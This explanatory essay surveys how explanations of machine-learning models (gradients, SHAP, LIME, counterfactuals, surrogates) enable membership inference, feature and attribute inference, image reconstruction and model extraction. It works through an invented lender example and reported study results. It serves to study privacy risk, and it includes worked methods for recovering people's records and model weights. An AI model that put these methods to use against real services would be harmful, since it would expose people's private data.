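Knowing whether someone's record was used to train a model can reveal sensitive information about them. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the best treatment for a disease. Anyone who discovers that a patient's record helped to train it can conclude that the patient has the disease. For the invented lender, every training record belongs to someone who took out a loan, so membership shows that a person borrowed there. Customers would probably mind this being revealed if the company lent only to people with bad debts, though they may not if it were an ordinary bank.

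Membership inference is older than explainable AI. Shokri and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Homer and colleagues inferred membership from aggregate genetic data supplied by the US National Institutes of Health and other organisations. Explanations have since given attackers another source of information, and Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that some of the vulnerable methods are in commercial use. *Explanations Leak* (2026) argues that leaks from explanations make the model itself more likely to count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because they can help to re-identify people.

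### What the explanation adds

An attacker can often infer membership without any explanation, because an overfitted model tends to be more confident about records it has trained on. A successful attack on a service that gives explanations therefore doesn't show that the explanations caused the leak. Oksuz and colleagues compare two attacks instead, and call the difference marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = M(prediction and explanation) − M(prediction only)

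M is any measure of the attack's success. The attacker's data, background knowledge and number of queries must be the same with and without the explanations. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, and an attack is right 60% of the time without the lender's explanations and 62% with them. The attack with explanations beats guessing by 12 percentage points, but the explanations account for only 2 of those points.

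Few studies make the comparison this cleanly, because many also give the attacker a new way of querying the model or a different attack program, so the improvement has several possible causes. The result also depends on what the service returns without the explanation. If the lender returns only "refused", an explanation may show how close the decision was, which the probability of 0.43 would have revealed directly. The same explanation can therefore have a large marginal leakage in a service that returns only labels and almost none in one that returns probabilities.

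### Counting confident guesses

Researchers usually test attacks on a set of records, half of which are members, and many report the share of correct answers. This average can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 1% of the members with near certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only slightly more than half the time, but the people it identifies have lost their privacy.

Two other numbers describe such an attack better. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The attacker can usually lower the false-positive rate by requiring stronger evidence, but this also catches fewer members. Researchers therefore fix a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the true-positive rate at that level. An attacker who flags records at random has equal true-positive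 and false-positive rates.

One attack that Oksuz and colleagues review has a true-positive rate of 5.13% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of 10,000 candidates were members, the attack would flag about 257 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, so about 84% of the flagged candidates would be members. If it treated the rest as non-members, its overall accuracy would be only 52%.

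Now suppose only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The attack flags about 5 of the members and 99 of the non-members, so about 5% of flagged candidates are members. That is five times better than picking at random, but too low to identify anyone with confidence. If the attack could catch the same share of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 34% of flagged candidates would be members. The danger therefore depends partly on how well the attacker can narrow down the candidates beforehand, which tests on evenly split data do not measure.

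### Small gradients around training records

Shokri and colleagues carried out the first extensive study of membership inference from feature attributions. Their main attack treats a small gradient as a sign that a record was in the training data. Training lowers the penalty on each training record by making the model more certain of that record's label. In a flexible model, this pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, a small change in one feature hardly affects the predicted probability, so the gradient is small.

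The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the lender. Each entry in the gradient of the probability is a weight multiplied by p(1 − p). For the refused applicant, with a score of −0.3, this factor is 0.244. For someone with a score of 5, it is 0.0066, or about 37 times smaller. To turn the explanation into a single number, the attacker calculates how far its entries spread around their average:

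variance = Σ(φᵢ − average of φ)²

This gives about 0.0027 for the refused applicant and 0.000002 for the person with a score of 5. The attacker chooses a threshold and treats any record with a value below it as a member of the training set.

The attack would fail against this lender, however, because its formula has only four parameters, too few to memorize individual borrowers. A person who had never borrowed but had a score of 5 would get the same tiny gradient as a past borrower with that score. The attack needs a model flexible enough to make more confident predictions for training records than for similar records outside the training data. If the lender explained the score instead of the probability, the gradient would be the same for everybody and would reveal nothing about who was in the training data.

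Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks trained on six datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Succeeded |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
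| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| Adult (US census) | 104 | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The researchers drew four samples from each dataset, trained a network on half of each sample, and ran the attack on every record in the sample. Repeating this 25 times gave up to 100 attacks per dataset. To choose a threshold, a real attacker would train shadow models, which are imitations of the target trained on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the shadow models, so they can see which threshold separates members from non-members. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold.

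On Adult and Hospital, where the networks had barely overfitted, every attack failed, including those that did not use explanations. But even heavy overfitting was not enough for the gradient attack to succeed on the photograph networks. The variance of the gradient differs so much between photographs that membership makes little visible difference.

The number of features also mattered. On artificial datasets with fewer than about 100 features, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between the size of the gradient and membership. The link appeared between about 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the networks began to fail even on their training data. With few features, the records lie close together, so non-members are as likely as members to be near the decision boundary. More features leave more empty space between records, so the model can more easily treat each one separately.

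When Shokri and colleagues combined the sources of information, they found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who already had the loss. The loss is the penalty used in training, and an attacker can calculate it from the true label and the model's probability. An attack that used only the predicted probabilities worked nearly as well as one that used the loss. In these experiments, gradients therefore helped an attacker mainly when the service returned explanations but withheld its probabilities.

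Attacks using explanations from LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing whether a record was in the training data. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, and Shokri and colleagues suggested that this protects the training data because the altered inputs are unlike anything the model has learned. They did not consider this a strength, because they argued that a good explanation should show when a model has memorised a record. Their evidence on LIME was limited because the method was slow, so they could test it only on models trained on 1,000 records. On the Purchase dataset, the attack using plain gradients also failed at that size, so the failure there may not have been due to LIME.

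### A separate test for each record

Huang and colleagues overcame the problem with photographs by giving each record its own test. The attacker trains several shadow models with the record and several without it, and explains the record's prediction in all of them to see how large the explanation tends to be in each group. The attacker then checks which group the target model's explanation resembles more.

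The absolute scores in a picture's explanation might add up to 2 on average when the picture was in the training data and 5 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A total of 2.5 from the target model would then be about 20 times more likely for a member than for a non-member. For a busier picture, the two averages might be 12 and 15, and a total of 12.5 would be equally strong evidence of membership. Applying the first picture's threshold to both pictures would miss the second one.

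The experiments used image models pretrained on a large collection of pictures and then adapted to a smaller one. The goal was to identify the pictures in the smaller collection. With gradient × input explanations on CIFAR-10, the older threshold attack identified 0.12% of these pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is close to chance. The new attack identified 9.3%, and an equivalent attack that used the loss identified 5.4%.

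This result qualifies the earlier finding about the loss, because here an explanation was the better source of information. But Huang and colleagues replaced the loss with the explanation and didn't test whether an attacker would gain by using both, so the result does not measure marginal leakage. They also say the attack needs no true labels, although their published procedure trains shadow models on the target record together with its label. Shokri and colleagues had rejected separate thresholds because of this need for the label. An attacker who doesn't know the label would have to guess it, perhaps from the model's own prediction.

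### Distance to a counterfactual

A counterfactual reveals roughly how far a record is from the decision boundary, so it can help show whether the record was in the training data, much as a gradient can. For the lender's formula, the straight-line distance from a person to the boundary is the absolute value of their score divided by 0.229. The refused applicant is 1.3 units away, and someone with a score of 5 is 21.8 units away. If training has pushed the boundary away from past borrowers, a long distance suggests that the person was one of them.

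Pawelczyk and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only one counterfactual per record. According to Oksuz and colleagues, its best-known result comes from HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, with counterfactuals generated by CCHVAE. That test produced the 5.13% true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack scored a random member higher than a random non-member 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But in several tests on the Adult data and on diabetes records, the same approach performed close to chance. A counterfactual generator does not always return the nearest point on the boundary, so the measured distance may depend as much on the generator as on the model.

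Ezzeddine and colleagues made a more direct comparison using EEG recordings of brain activity. Their attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% of the time with them. The 19-point difference, or marginal leakage, is one of the largest that Oksuz and colleagues report for membership inference. Both percentages are average accuracies, so they do not measure how many people the attacker could identify with confidence.

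### Using the explanation to choose what to change

In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who uses the explanation to rank the parts of a picture by importance, instead of measuring the explanation itself. The attacker alters the most or least important parts step by step and records how the model's confidence falls. Members and non-members tend to produce different confidence curves, and the attacker trains a program to tell them apart.

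Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a typical test on CIFAR-100, the attack identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, depending on which of seven explanation methods it used. However, Liu and colleagues also ran a version without explanations, which divided each picture into segments and altered those, and it too was much better than older attacks. Much of the improvement therefore came from querying the model repeatedly with altered pictures, which an attacker can do even if the service provides no explanations.

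Later results suggest the same. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack with a version of this one that also uses information about the model's loss. On CIFAR-100, that version identifies 15.7% to 16.5% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whichever of the seven explanation methods it uses. If its success came mostly from the explanations, such different methods would probably not give such similar results.

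An attacker can also produce the explanation independently. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues on a service that returns only labels, so withholding explanations would not stop it. The attacker estimates which features matter, uses them to choose up to 500 altered copies of a record, and infers the model's confidence from the labels returned. The attack concentrates on records that seem especially vulnerable, so it is often right about those but reveals little about the rest.

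### Surrogates that copy too much

A global surrogate can expose training records without displaying them. Suppose the lender fits a large decision tree to its network's predictions on past loans. If one past borrower had an unusually high income and an enormous debt, the tree might contain a branch that applies only to them. An attacker who knows the borrower's finances could find that branch and reasonably suspect that the borrower's record produced it.

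*Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global Explainers* (Naretto and Monreale, 2022) measured this kind of risk by attacking both the original model and its surrogate, and found that surrogates based on interpretable trees increased the exposure. Oksuz and colleagues add that the surrogate can leak more than the original classifier, and that the leakage depends on how closely it imitates the original and how much it overfits. Developers therefore face a tradeoff between privacy and explanation quality, because a closer imitation is also a more faithful explanation.

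*Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto and Monreale, 2025) presents a framework that extends the tests to surrogates for single predictions, which may also put people in the training data at risk. Limiting queries would not stop such attacks on a published global surrogate.

### Explanations made of training records

The attacks on gradients, counterfactuals and surrogates rely on indirect evidence, which an attacker does not need when explanations include training records. If a service explains a prediction by listing the most influential training records, an attacker can submit a person's record and see whether it appears in the list. If it does, the person was certainly in the training data.

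Shokri and colleagues tested how often training records appear in their own explanations, using logistic regression on about 2,000 records at a time. When the service listed the five most influential records, this happened for 63% of the Hospital training records, 21% of the Adult records and 24% of the pictures in a collection of dogs and fish.

The attacker then tried to recover whole datasets without knowing any records in advance. Random queries worked badly, because a few unusual records, often mislabelled ones, influence so many predictions that they appear in almost every explanation. After 1,000 random queries that returned ten records each, the attacker had recovered less than 2% of the dog and fish pictures.

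Their better attack avoids records it has already found. The attacker queries a point, receives a training record with its influence score, and queries nearby points to find the region where that record has no influence. The next query comes from that region, so it must return a different record. Each discovery confines the search to a region with one fewer dimension, so the number of features limits how many records the attacker can recover.

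The results follow this limit. Each dog and fish picture had 2,048 features from a pretrained network, and the attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training pictures (99.4%). It recovered about 92 of 2,000 records from Adult, which has 104 features, and about 81 from Hospital, which has 127. These are roughly 4–5% of each dataset, but every one is a complete record of a real person. At about 2,048 queries per picture, the image attack would have needed more than 3.5 million queries, which a service that monitors its users ought to detect.

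Records from small groups were often at greater risk. Pictures of birds made up 0.6% of the dog and fish collection, and 84% of them appeared in their own explanations, compared with 24% of all pictures. In the Hospital data, the share was 100% for children under ten and 63% overall. These children made up only 0.2% of the patients, or about four in each training set, so the exact figure is uncertain. In the Adult data, the share was 40% for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 21% overall.

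However, Black people in the Adult data were less exposed than average, at 16%, and people under 20 were hardly exposed, at 1%. Only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 in the full dataset earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict low incomes for this group without relying on any one member of it. Belonging to a small group seems to matter mainly when it makes a person's outcome hard to predict from other people's records. This fits the memorisation score, which is high for records that a model can label correctly only if it was trained on them.

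Some explanations contain training records in less obvious ways. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) designed attacks on seven explanation methods and tested five of those methods. They described their work as a comparison of SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals, but LIME is not among the seven. They used heart-disease and census records, three types of model, and test sets in which half the records had been used in training.

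Their attack on SHAP was highly accurate in every test, but it requires a published dependence plot as well as the target's own SHAP report. The plot has a dot for every training record, showing a feature's value and its SHAP value. The attacker looks for a dot that matches the target on every feature. A match would prove little for the lender's linear formula, because everyone with an income of 30 gets the same −0.5 for income. In a model whose features interact, the SHAP value for income also depends on the person's other features, so a match on every feature is rarely a coincidence.

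Müssener and colleagues set DiCE to return real training records as counterfactuals. The attacker asks for a counterfactual for the target, then for a counterfactual for the record DiCE returns. If the target was in the training data, the second request may well return it, because it is close to the first record and received the opposite prediction. This attack was right more than 60% of the time in every test. The same setting let an attacker collect training records by asking for explanations of invented people. Neither attack would work if DiCE constructed artificial examples instead.

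Another common type of chart has one curve for each training record, showing how the model's prediction for that record would change if a single feature changed. At the feature's actual value, the curve passes through the record's actual prediction. An attacker who knows which curve in each chart belongs to the same person can look for a prediction that all of that person's curves share. If there is only one, the attacker can read the whole record off the charts. Müssener and colleagues recovered many records this way from neural networks, whose predictions were nearly all different, and none from decision trees, which predicted only 0 or 1.

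The comparison therefore shows what happens when an organisation publishes a plot of its training data or lets a program reproduce records from it. It does not show that SHAP is generally more dangerous than DiCE. Müssener and colleagues also report only average results on evenly split data, so the accuracy of the DiCE attack in particular is a poor guide to how many people an attacker could identify in a larger population.

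### Why no ranking of methods holds

DeepLeak is the broadest comparison so far, with 15 explanation methods and three image datasets. Its attacker sees only the explanation, without the label or the probability. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Ben Hmida and colleagues report these true-positive rates for six of the methods at their usual settings:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
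|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4% | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| Guided Backprop | 10.9% | 45.3% | 6.6% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% | 16.4% | 43.5% |
| Gradient × input | 2.4% | 24.7% | 46.4% |
| Occlusion | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Anchors finds a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same, and Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures how the prediction changes. Occlusion leaks the least of the six on every dataset, but the order of the other five varies by dataset. Guided Backprop leaks nearly three times as much as Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-100 but less than a sixth as much on traffic signs. Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most vulnerable, but Anchors, which uses no gradients, leaks the most of all 15 methods on two of the three datasets.

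The percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The attacker trains a program to separate members from non-members, and in the main experiments the non-members came from a different kind of data. If the non-members in the final test differed in the same way, the program could succeed by recognising the kind of picture. When the researchers trained it on members and non-members of the same kind, the true-positive rates for seven methods on CIFAR-10 were only 0.07% to 0.52%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. They also ran each attack 20 times with different random choices and kept the best result. The attacker also had part of the target's training data. When the attacker's data was separate from the target's, the figure for LIME on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, though the figures for some other methods rose slightly.

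Even so, LIME's results cast doubt on the earlier suggestion that methods based on altered inputs are safe. The attacker's knowledge of the model can also change which explanation method leaks more. When the shadow model's design was very different from the target's, attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.9% to zero for Guided Backprop but rose from 4.9% to 6.8% for Integrated Gradients.

Ben Hmida and colleagues looked for properties of explanations that account for differences in leakage better than the method's name does. They found that explanations leaked more when they gave high scores to only a few features, contained extreme values, or changed a lot after small changes to the input. They reduced the leakage by adjusting the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues also consider sensitivity and sparsity better guides to leakage than the type of method.

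Leakage depends on the model and its data at least as much as on the explanation method. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, using gradient × input explanations, the attacker identified 20.3% of the training records in a dataset of food photographs but only 0.9% in a dataset of traffic signs, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Overfitting and a large number of features per record both make leakage more likely. Within one dataset, the people whose records are hardest to predict from the others usually face the greatest risk, so the average risk can be low even when a few people are highly exposed.

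The lender therefore cannot judge its risk from the explanation method alone. An attacker could learn very little about the training records from its four-parameter formula, which was trained on thousands of ordinary loans, even if the lender sent every applicant a SHAP report. With a network that used hundreds of features, the same report might be risky, especially if the lender had previously returned only "approved" or "refused". A report that included past borrowers' records would expose those borrowers under either model.

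## What explanations reveal about the person explained and about the model

Membership inference threatens people whose records were used to train a model. An explanation can also expose the model itself and the explained record, which is the input behind the prediction. Suppose the lender finished training its model last year and the applicant applied today. An attack on the training data cannot expose the applicant's record, because that record was not in the data. But the lender calculates the explanation's scores from the applicant's income, debt and time in the job, so the scores carry information about all three, even if the model memorised no training records.

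In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs all or part of a private record from a model's outputs or explanations. Recovering only a hidden characteristic, such as race, is usually called attribute inference. Oksuz and colleagues treat this as partial inversion, while *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) lists it separately. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of the model from its answers.

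Applicants already know their own income, so the danger in inversion comes from someone who obtains another person's report. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) suggest in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* that a company might send explanations to an outside firm that analyses its models, or that customers might post them on social media. Some reports print the person's features next to the scores, so a thief can read the features directly. Inversion matters when an organisation has left the features out and therefore treats the scores as harmless.

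### Working back from Shapley values

For the lender's formula, each Shapley value is the feature's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can turn this round:

xᵢ = average of xᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ

| Feature | Average | Shapley value | Weight | Shapley value ÷ weight | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −10 | 30 |
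| Debt | 8 | −0.4 | −0.10 | 4 | 12 |
| Years in job | 5 | −0.6 | 0.20 | −3 | 2 |

The last column is the applicant's complete record. Rounding the scores would make it only slightly less precise. If the letter gives one decimal place, a score of −0.5 could be anything from −0.55 to −0.45, which puts the income between 29,000 and 31,000 euros.

Keeping the weights and averages secret doesn't help much either, because an attacker can work them out by submitting invented loan applications. Suppose income gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in an application with an income of 50, and −1.0 in one with an income of 20. The Shapley value changes by 1.5 over an income difference of 30, so the weight is 0.05. The value reaches zero at an income of 40, which is the average. If the two applications also differ in debt and time in the job, the attacker can work out those weights and averages from them too.

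*Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics* (Toma and Kikuchi, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The attacker has some records from a similar population, requests explanations for them, and fits a linear formula that predicts each feature from the Shapley values. If the target model is also linear and the attacker has more records than there are features, the formula recovers new people's features exactly. In the lender example, four suitably varied records would be enough.

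The proof assumes exact Shapley values. It also requires every weight to be nonzero, because the attacker divides by the weights. A feature that the model ignores has a Shapley value of zero for everybody, so the feature's own value stays hidden. The attacker also has to choose the right kind of formula. In a small artificial example, a linear attack on a linear model made no error, but a decision-tree attack on the same explanations was wrong by about one standard deviation on average.

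Toma and Kikuchi then tested five types of model on census, bank-marketing and credit-card records. The linear model was the easiest to attack, though some error remained when the attacker had few records. They attribute this error to the sampling that programs use to approximate Shapley values.

Interactions between features make the calculation harder. When the lender adds its 0.6-point penalty for having both a debt above 10 and less than three years in the job, the applicant's Shapley values become −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9. An attacker who used the simple formula would wrongly get a debt of 15 and half a year in the job. An attacker who knew about the penalty would remove its 0.3-point share from both the debt and job values and recover 12 and 2 as before.

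Some explanations cannot be reversed. If the lender explains the decision instead of the score, each of the applicant's features gets −1/3. Someone with an income of 31 and the same debt and time in the job would get the same numbers, as would many other refused applicants, so the attacker could narrow the possibilities but not pick out one record.

A counterfactual may reveal features more directly. Suppose the lender writes that a person with an income of 36, a debt of 12 and two years in the job would have got the loan. A reader who knows that the lender changed only the income learns the applicant's exact debt and time in the job. Changing fewer features makes a counterfactual easier to use, but it also leaves more of the original record in the explanation.

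### Tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM tools

Real models are rarely as simple as the lender's, so Luo and colleagues first asked how much a Shapley value can reveal in general. They estimate the information it carries about its feature, in bits, as

I = ½·log₂(σₛ²/σₑ²)

Here σₛ is the standard deviation of the feature's Shapley values across people, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the random error from sampling. If σₛ is four times σₑ, the score carries two bits of information, roughly enough to tell which of four equally common ranges the feature falls in. The score carries no information only when it is pure noise, which also makes it useless as an explanation. The formula assumes normal distributions and ignores the effect of the person's other features, so it is a rough guide when features interact.

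They then designed attacks for two situations. In one, the attacker has records from the same population as the victim, perhaps because the attacker is a competing bank. The attacker submits these records to the service, collects the explanations, and trains a small neural network to turn explanations back into features.

In the other situation, the attacker has no such data and makes up random inputs. To estimate a victim's income, the attacker finds the invented applications whose income scores are closest to the victim's and averages their incomes. If those incomes are too spread out, the attacker makes no estimate.

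Luo and colleagues ran these attacks against models they had deployed on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and against IBM's explanation software running on their own computers. They therefore tested the companies' explanation tools without taking any real customers' data. With 100 queries and data from the right population, the estimates were off by an average of about 10% of a feature's range. If incomes ranged from 10,000 to 110,000 euros, that would be an error of about 10,000 euros. Raising the number of queries to 1,600 improved the estimates only slightly.

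For a neural network trained on the Adult census data, the attack's average error was 7.7% of the range, compared with 19.3% for copying the features of a randomly chosen person. This baseline is weak because an attacker with population data could instead guess the typical value of each feature, which usually gives a smaller error. The attack probably still did better than that, but by less than the two percentages suggest.

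According to the paper's summary, the attacker estimated at least 30% of the features without population data, with an average error of 14%. In the detailed results for 100 queries on Google's service, this share ranges from 28% to 95%, depending on the model and dataset. The paper calls the share the success rate, although it includes every feature the attack estimated, however inaccurately.

The errors behind these averages also differed between features. In an artificial dataset where only three of twelve features mattered, the errors were 4–6% of the range for those three and 12–13% for the other nine. An explanation therefore reveals most about the facts that most affected the prediction, which a person may particularly want to keep private. Neural networks were generally easier to attack than collections of decision trees, because their outputs change more smoothly.

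Luo and colleagues originally supported the attack with a theorem, but withdrew the theorem after finding an error in its proof. The revised paper relies on the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same Shapley values. The experimental results stand, but they don't guarantee that an attacker can reverse the explanations of every model.

Results for LIME are mixed. On the Adult network, the same attack on LIME had an average error of 18.8%, hardly better than copying a random person. Toma and Kikuchi found that LIME leaked features for all their models, though less than Shapley values did. How much LIME reveals may depend on the version. If it replaces the lender's features with average values, its coefficients are the same −0.5, −0.4 and −0.6 as the Shapley values and reveal just as much. If it fits a slope to each feature instead, its coefficients are the lender's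 weights, which are the same for every applicant and so reveal nothing about any of them.

### Inferring race and sex

Organisations leave some characteristics out of their models because they are sensitive. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tests whether an attacker can still infer them from the model's explanations. Duddu and Boutet trained neural networks on census, COMPAS, law-school and credit-card records, and explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two other feature attribution methods. The attacker had similar records that included race and sex, and used them to train a program to predict race and sex from an explanation.

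The F1 score measures the attack's success from 0 to 1, combining precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). When race and sex were inputs to the model, the attack's average score was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. This is easy to explain for a linear model, where a feature with only two possible values has only two possible Shapley values, so the Shapley value reveals the feature's value.

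When the researchers withheld race and sex from both the training data and the input, the scores were still 0.83 and 0.77. Other features can act as proxies. Suppose that the lender never recorded anyone's sex, but 60% of its customers with less than three years in the job are women, compared with 40% of the rest. An attacker who sees −0.6 for time in the job can work out that the applicant has been there for two years, and guess that the applicant is a woman. The guess will often be wrong, but it is better than chance.

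The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. If 60% of people belong to a group, an attacker who answers "yes" for everybody has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75. On the credit-card data with sex withheld, the attack had a precision of about 0.60 and an F1 score of 0.72 to 0.74, so it may have done no better than answering "yes" for everybody.

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations give an attacker more than predictions do. Their figures support this when race and sex are inputs. An earlier attack that used only predictions averaged about 0.85 for race and 0.79 for sex, and explanations added roughly 0.07 and 0.09. When race and sex were withheld, the case that sounds most alarming, explanations leaked almost nothing beyond what predictions did. The prediction attack averaged 0.83 for race and 0.79 for sex, almost the same as the attack on explanations.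 Giving the attacker both predictions and explanations didn't consistently help either.

The risk also depends on what the attacker already knows. When the model doesn't use race, the explanation depends only on the person's other features. An attacker who already knows those features could predict race from them directly and would learn nothing more about it from the explanation. The explanation is a threat when the attacker sees it without the features, for example in a leaked report.

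### Rebuilding a picture from its heat map

A heat map has a similar layout to the picture it explains. If a network recognises faces from the eyes and mouth, the map shows where in the frame they are. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, 2021) describes networks trained to reconstruct the original image from a model's prediction and its explanation. They did significantly better than networks that used the prediction alone.

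According to Oksuz and colleagues, the best design kept the positions of the highlighted areas instead of flattening the map into a list of numbers. Reconstruction also improved when the attacker had separate maps for several possible classes, because each map highlighted different parts of the picture. A hospital that shows doctors one map for each possible disease would give them a fuller explanation but also disclose more of the scan to anyone who obtained the maps.

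Zhao also improved reconstruction for models that gave no explanations, by having the attacker generate substitutes.

The privacy loss from a reconstructed picture is hard to measure. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a blurry face may still be recognisable, while a reconstruction can score well on similarity mainly because it gets the background right. They recommend also testing whether someone can identify the person or a sensitive trait from the reconstruction.

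### Copying a model from its gradients

The gradient of the lender's score reveals the model's three weights but nothing about the applicant. An applicant who also knows the score can work out the constant and so recover the whole model from one explanation.

Explaining the probability instead would not prevent this, because each entry is then a weight multiplied by p(1 − p). If the lender also returns the probability of 0.43, the applicant can divide by 0.244 to recover the weights.

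An attacker needs more queries to recover a more complex model, but gradients still greatly reduce the number. Milli and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, showed that under certain assumptions an attacker needs on the order of h·log h gradients to recover a network with one hidden layer of h units. An attacker who sees only labels needs at least on the order of d·h queries, where d is the number of input features. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units would take about 460 gradient queries, or at least 78,400 label queries. Fewer gradient queries are needed because each gradient contains a number for every feature, whereas a label such as "refused" gives only one of two possible outcomes.

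In an experiment on handwritten digits, Milli and colleagues' copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. The difference in information is smaller, because each picture has 784 pixels and ten gradients therefore contain at least 7,840 numbers. But the number of queries matters more when a service limits or charges for them. With two larger image networks and a lower accuracy target, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

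An attacker who has no suitable pictures to submit needs many more queries. Miura and colleagues generated artificial pictures and used the returned gradients to train a copy of a network that classifies photographs. The copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries would be hard to hide from a service that monitors its users.

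Both experiments changed the kind of information the attacker received, so they don't isolate what an explanation adds to an ordinary prediction. Yan and colleagues came closer by training copies with and without heat maps in the same design. The heat maps raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple image datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on the harder CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

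Feature scores can also guide an attacker's choice of queries. In AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker uses LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter most near one input, then changes those features to explore the decision boundary. After 100 queries, its copy of a logistic regression model for breast-cancer data was very similar to the original. The method did not work on images because scores for single pixels gave too little guidance.

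### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Counterfactuals give away the boundary directly. The applicant's three single-change counterfactuals, in the order income, debt and years, are (30, 9, 2), (36, 12, 2) and (30, 12, 3.5). A flat boundary has the form

a·income + b·debt + c·years = 1

Putting each point into this equation gives three equations with three unknowns:

- 30a + 9b + 2c = 1
- 36a + 12b + 2c = 1
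- 30a + 12b + 3.5c = 1

The only solution is a = 0.05, b = −0.10 and c = 0.20, which is the lender's boundary. The points have to be independent, because many flat boundaries would fit three points on a single straight line.

The attacker can now predict every decision but not yet every probability, because doubling the weights and the constant would leave the boundary in place but move the probabilities further from 0.5. One returned probability is enough to determine the scale. The applicant's probability of 0.43 corresponds to a score of about −0.3, which confirms that the attacker's scale is right.

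A single counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear model's decision boundary if it is the nearest point on that boundary by straight-line distance. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes are in the same proportion as the weights. For the applicant, the changes are about +0.29 in income, −0.57 in debt and +1.14 in years, a ratio of 1 to −2 to 4, which matches the weights. The counterfactual also shows where the boundary is. Oksuz and colleagues report that Otto and colleagues proved similar results for linear models in 2026, assuming the service returns mathematically exact counterfactuals. Real services may round the values or return a point beyond the boundary, which would give the attacker an approximation.

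An attacker can copy a model with a more complicated boundary by training on the original inputs together with their counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues did this for the Adult data, and with 1,000 queries their copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases. The attacker knew each feature's distribution but not how the features were related. In some tests, the attack used no knowledge of the distributions and still beat an older attack that had full knowledge of them and eight times as many labels. Offering users several different counterfactuals made copying easier, because each one revealed another part of the boundary.

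Counterfactuals usually lie just across the model's decision boundary from the original input, so a copy of the model trained on them can end up with the boundary in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues therefore also requested the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gave them points on both sides and made copying more efficient.

Decision trees are especially exposed because each of their boundaries is a fixed threshold. If a tree refuses anyone whose income is below 35,000 euros, an applicant with an income of 30,000 who asks for the nearest approved case learns that threshold from one answer. An attacker who saw only approvals and refusals would need about ten queries to find it to the nearest 100 euros between 0 and 100,000, if each query halved the remaining range, and a large tree has many thresholds.

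Khouna and colleagues exploited this weakness to rebuild decision trees and random forests that gave the same answer as the original for every input. They used counterfactuals that were the closest available in their neighbourhood, and in many tests needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older method. They also checked agreement on inputs spread evenly over all possible values. A copy can agree with a tree on nearly all ordinary applicants and still lack a branch for rare ones, so Aïvodji and colleagues' 93% agreement does not mean the copy had learned 93% of the model.

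### How a copied model endangers people

A copied model threatens its owner's business and raises questions of trade-secret law. It can also threaten people's privacy because, as Oksuz and colleagues note, an attacker can use the copy to prepare membership inference or inversion attacks.

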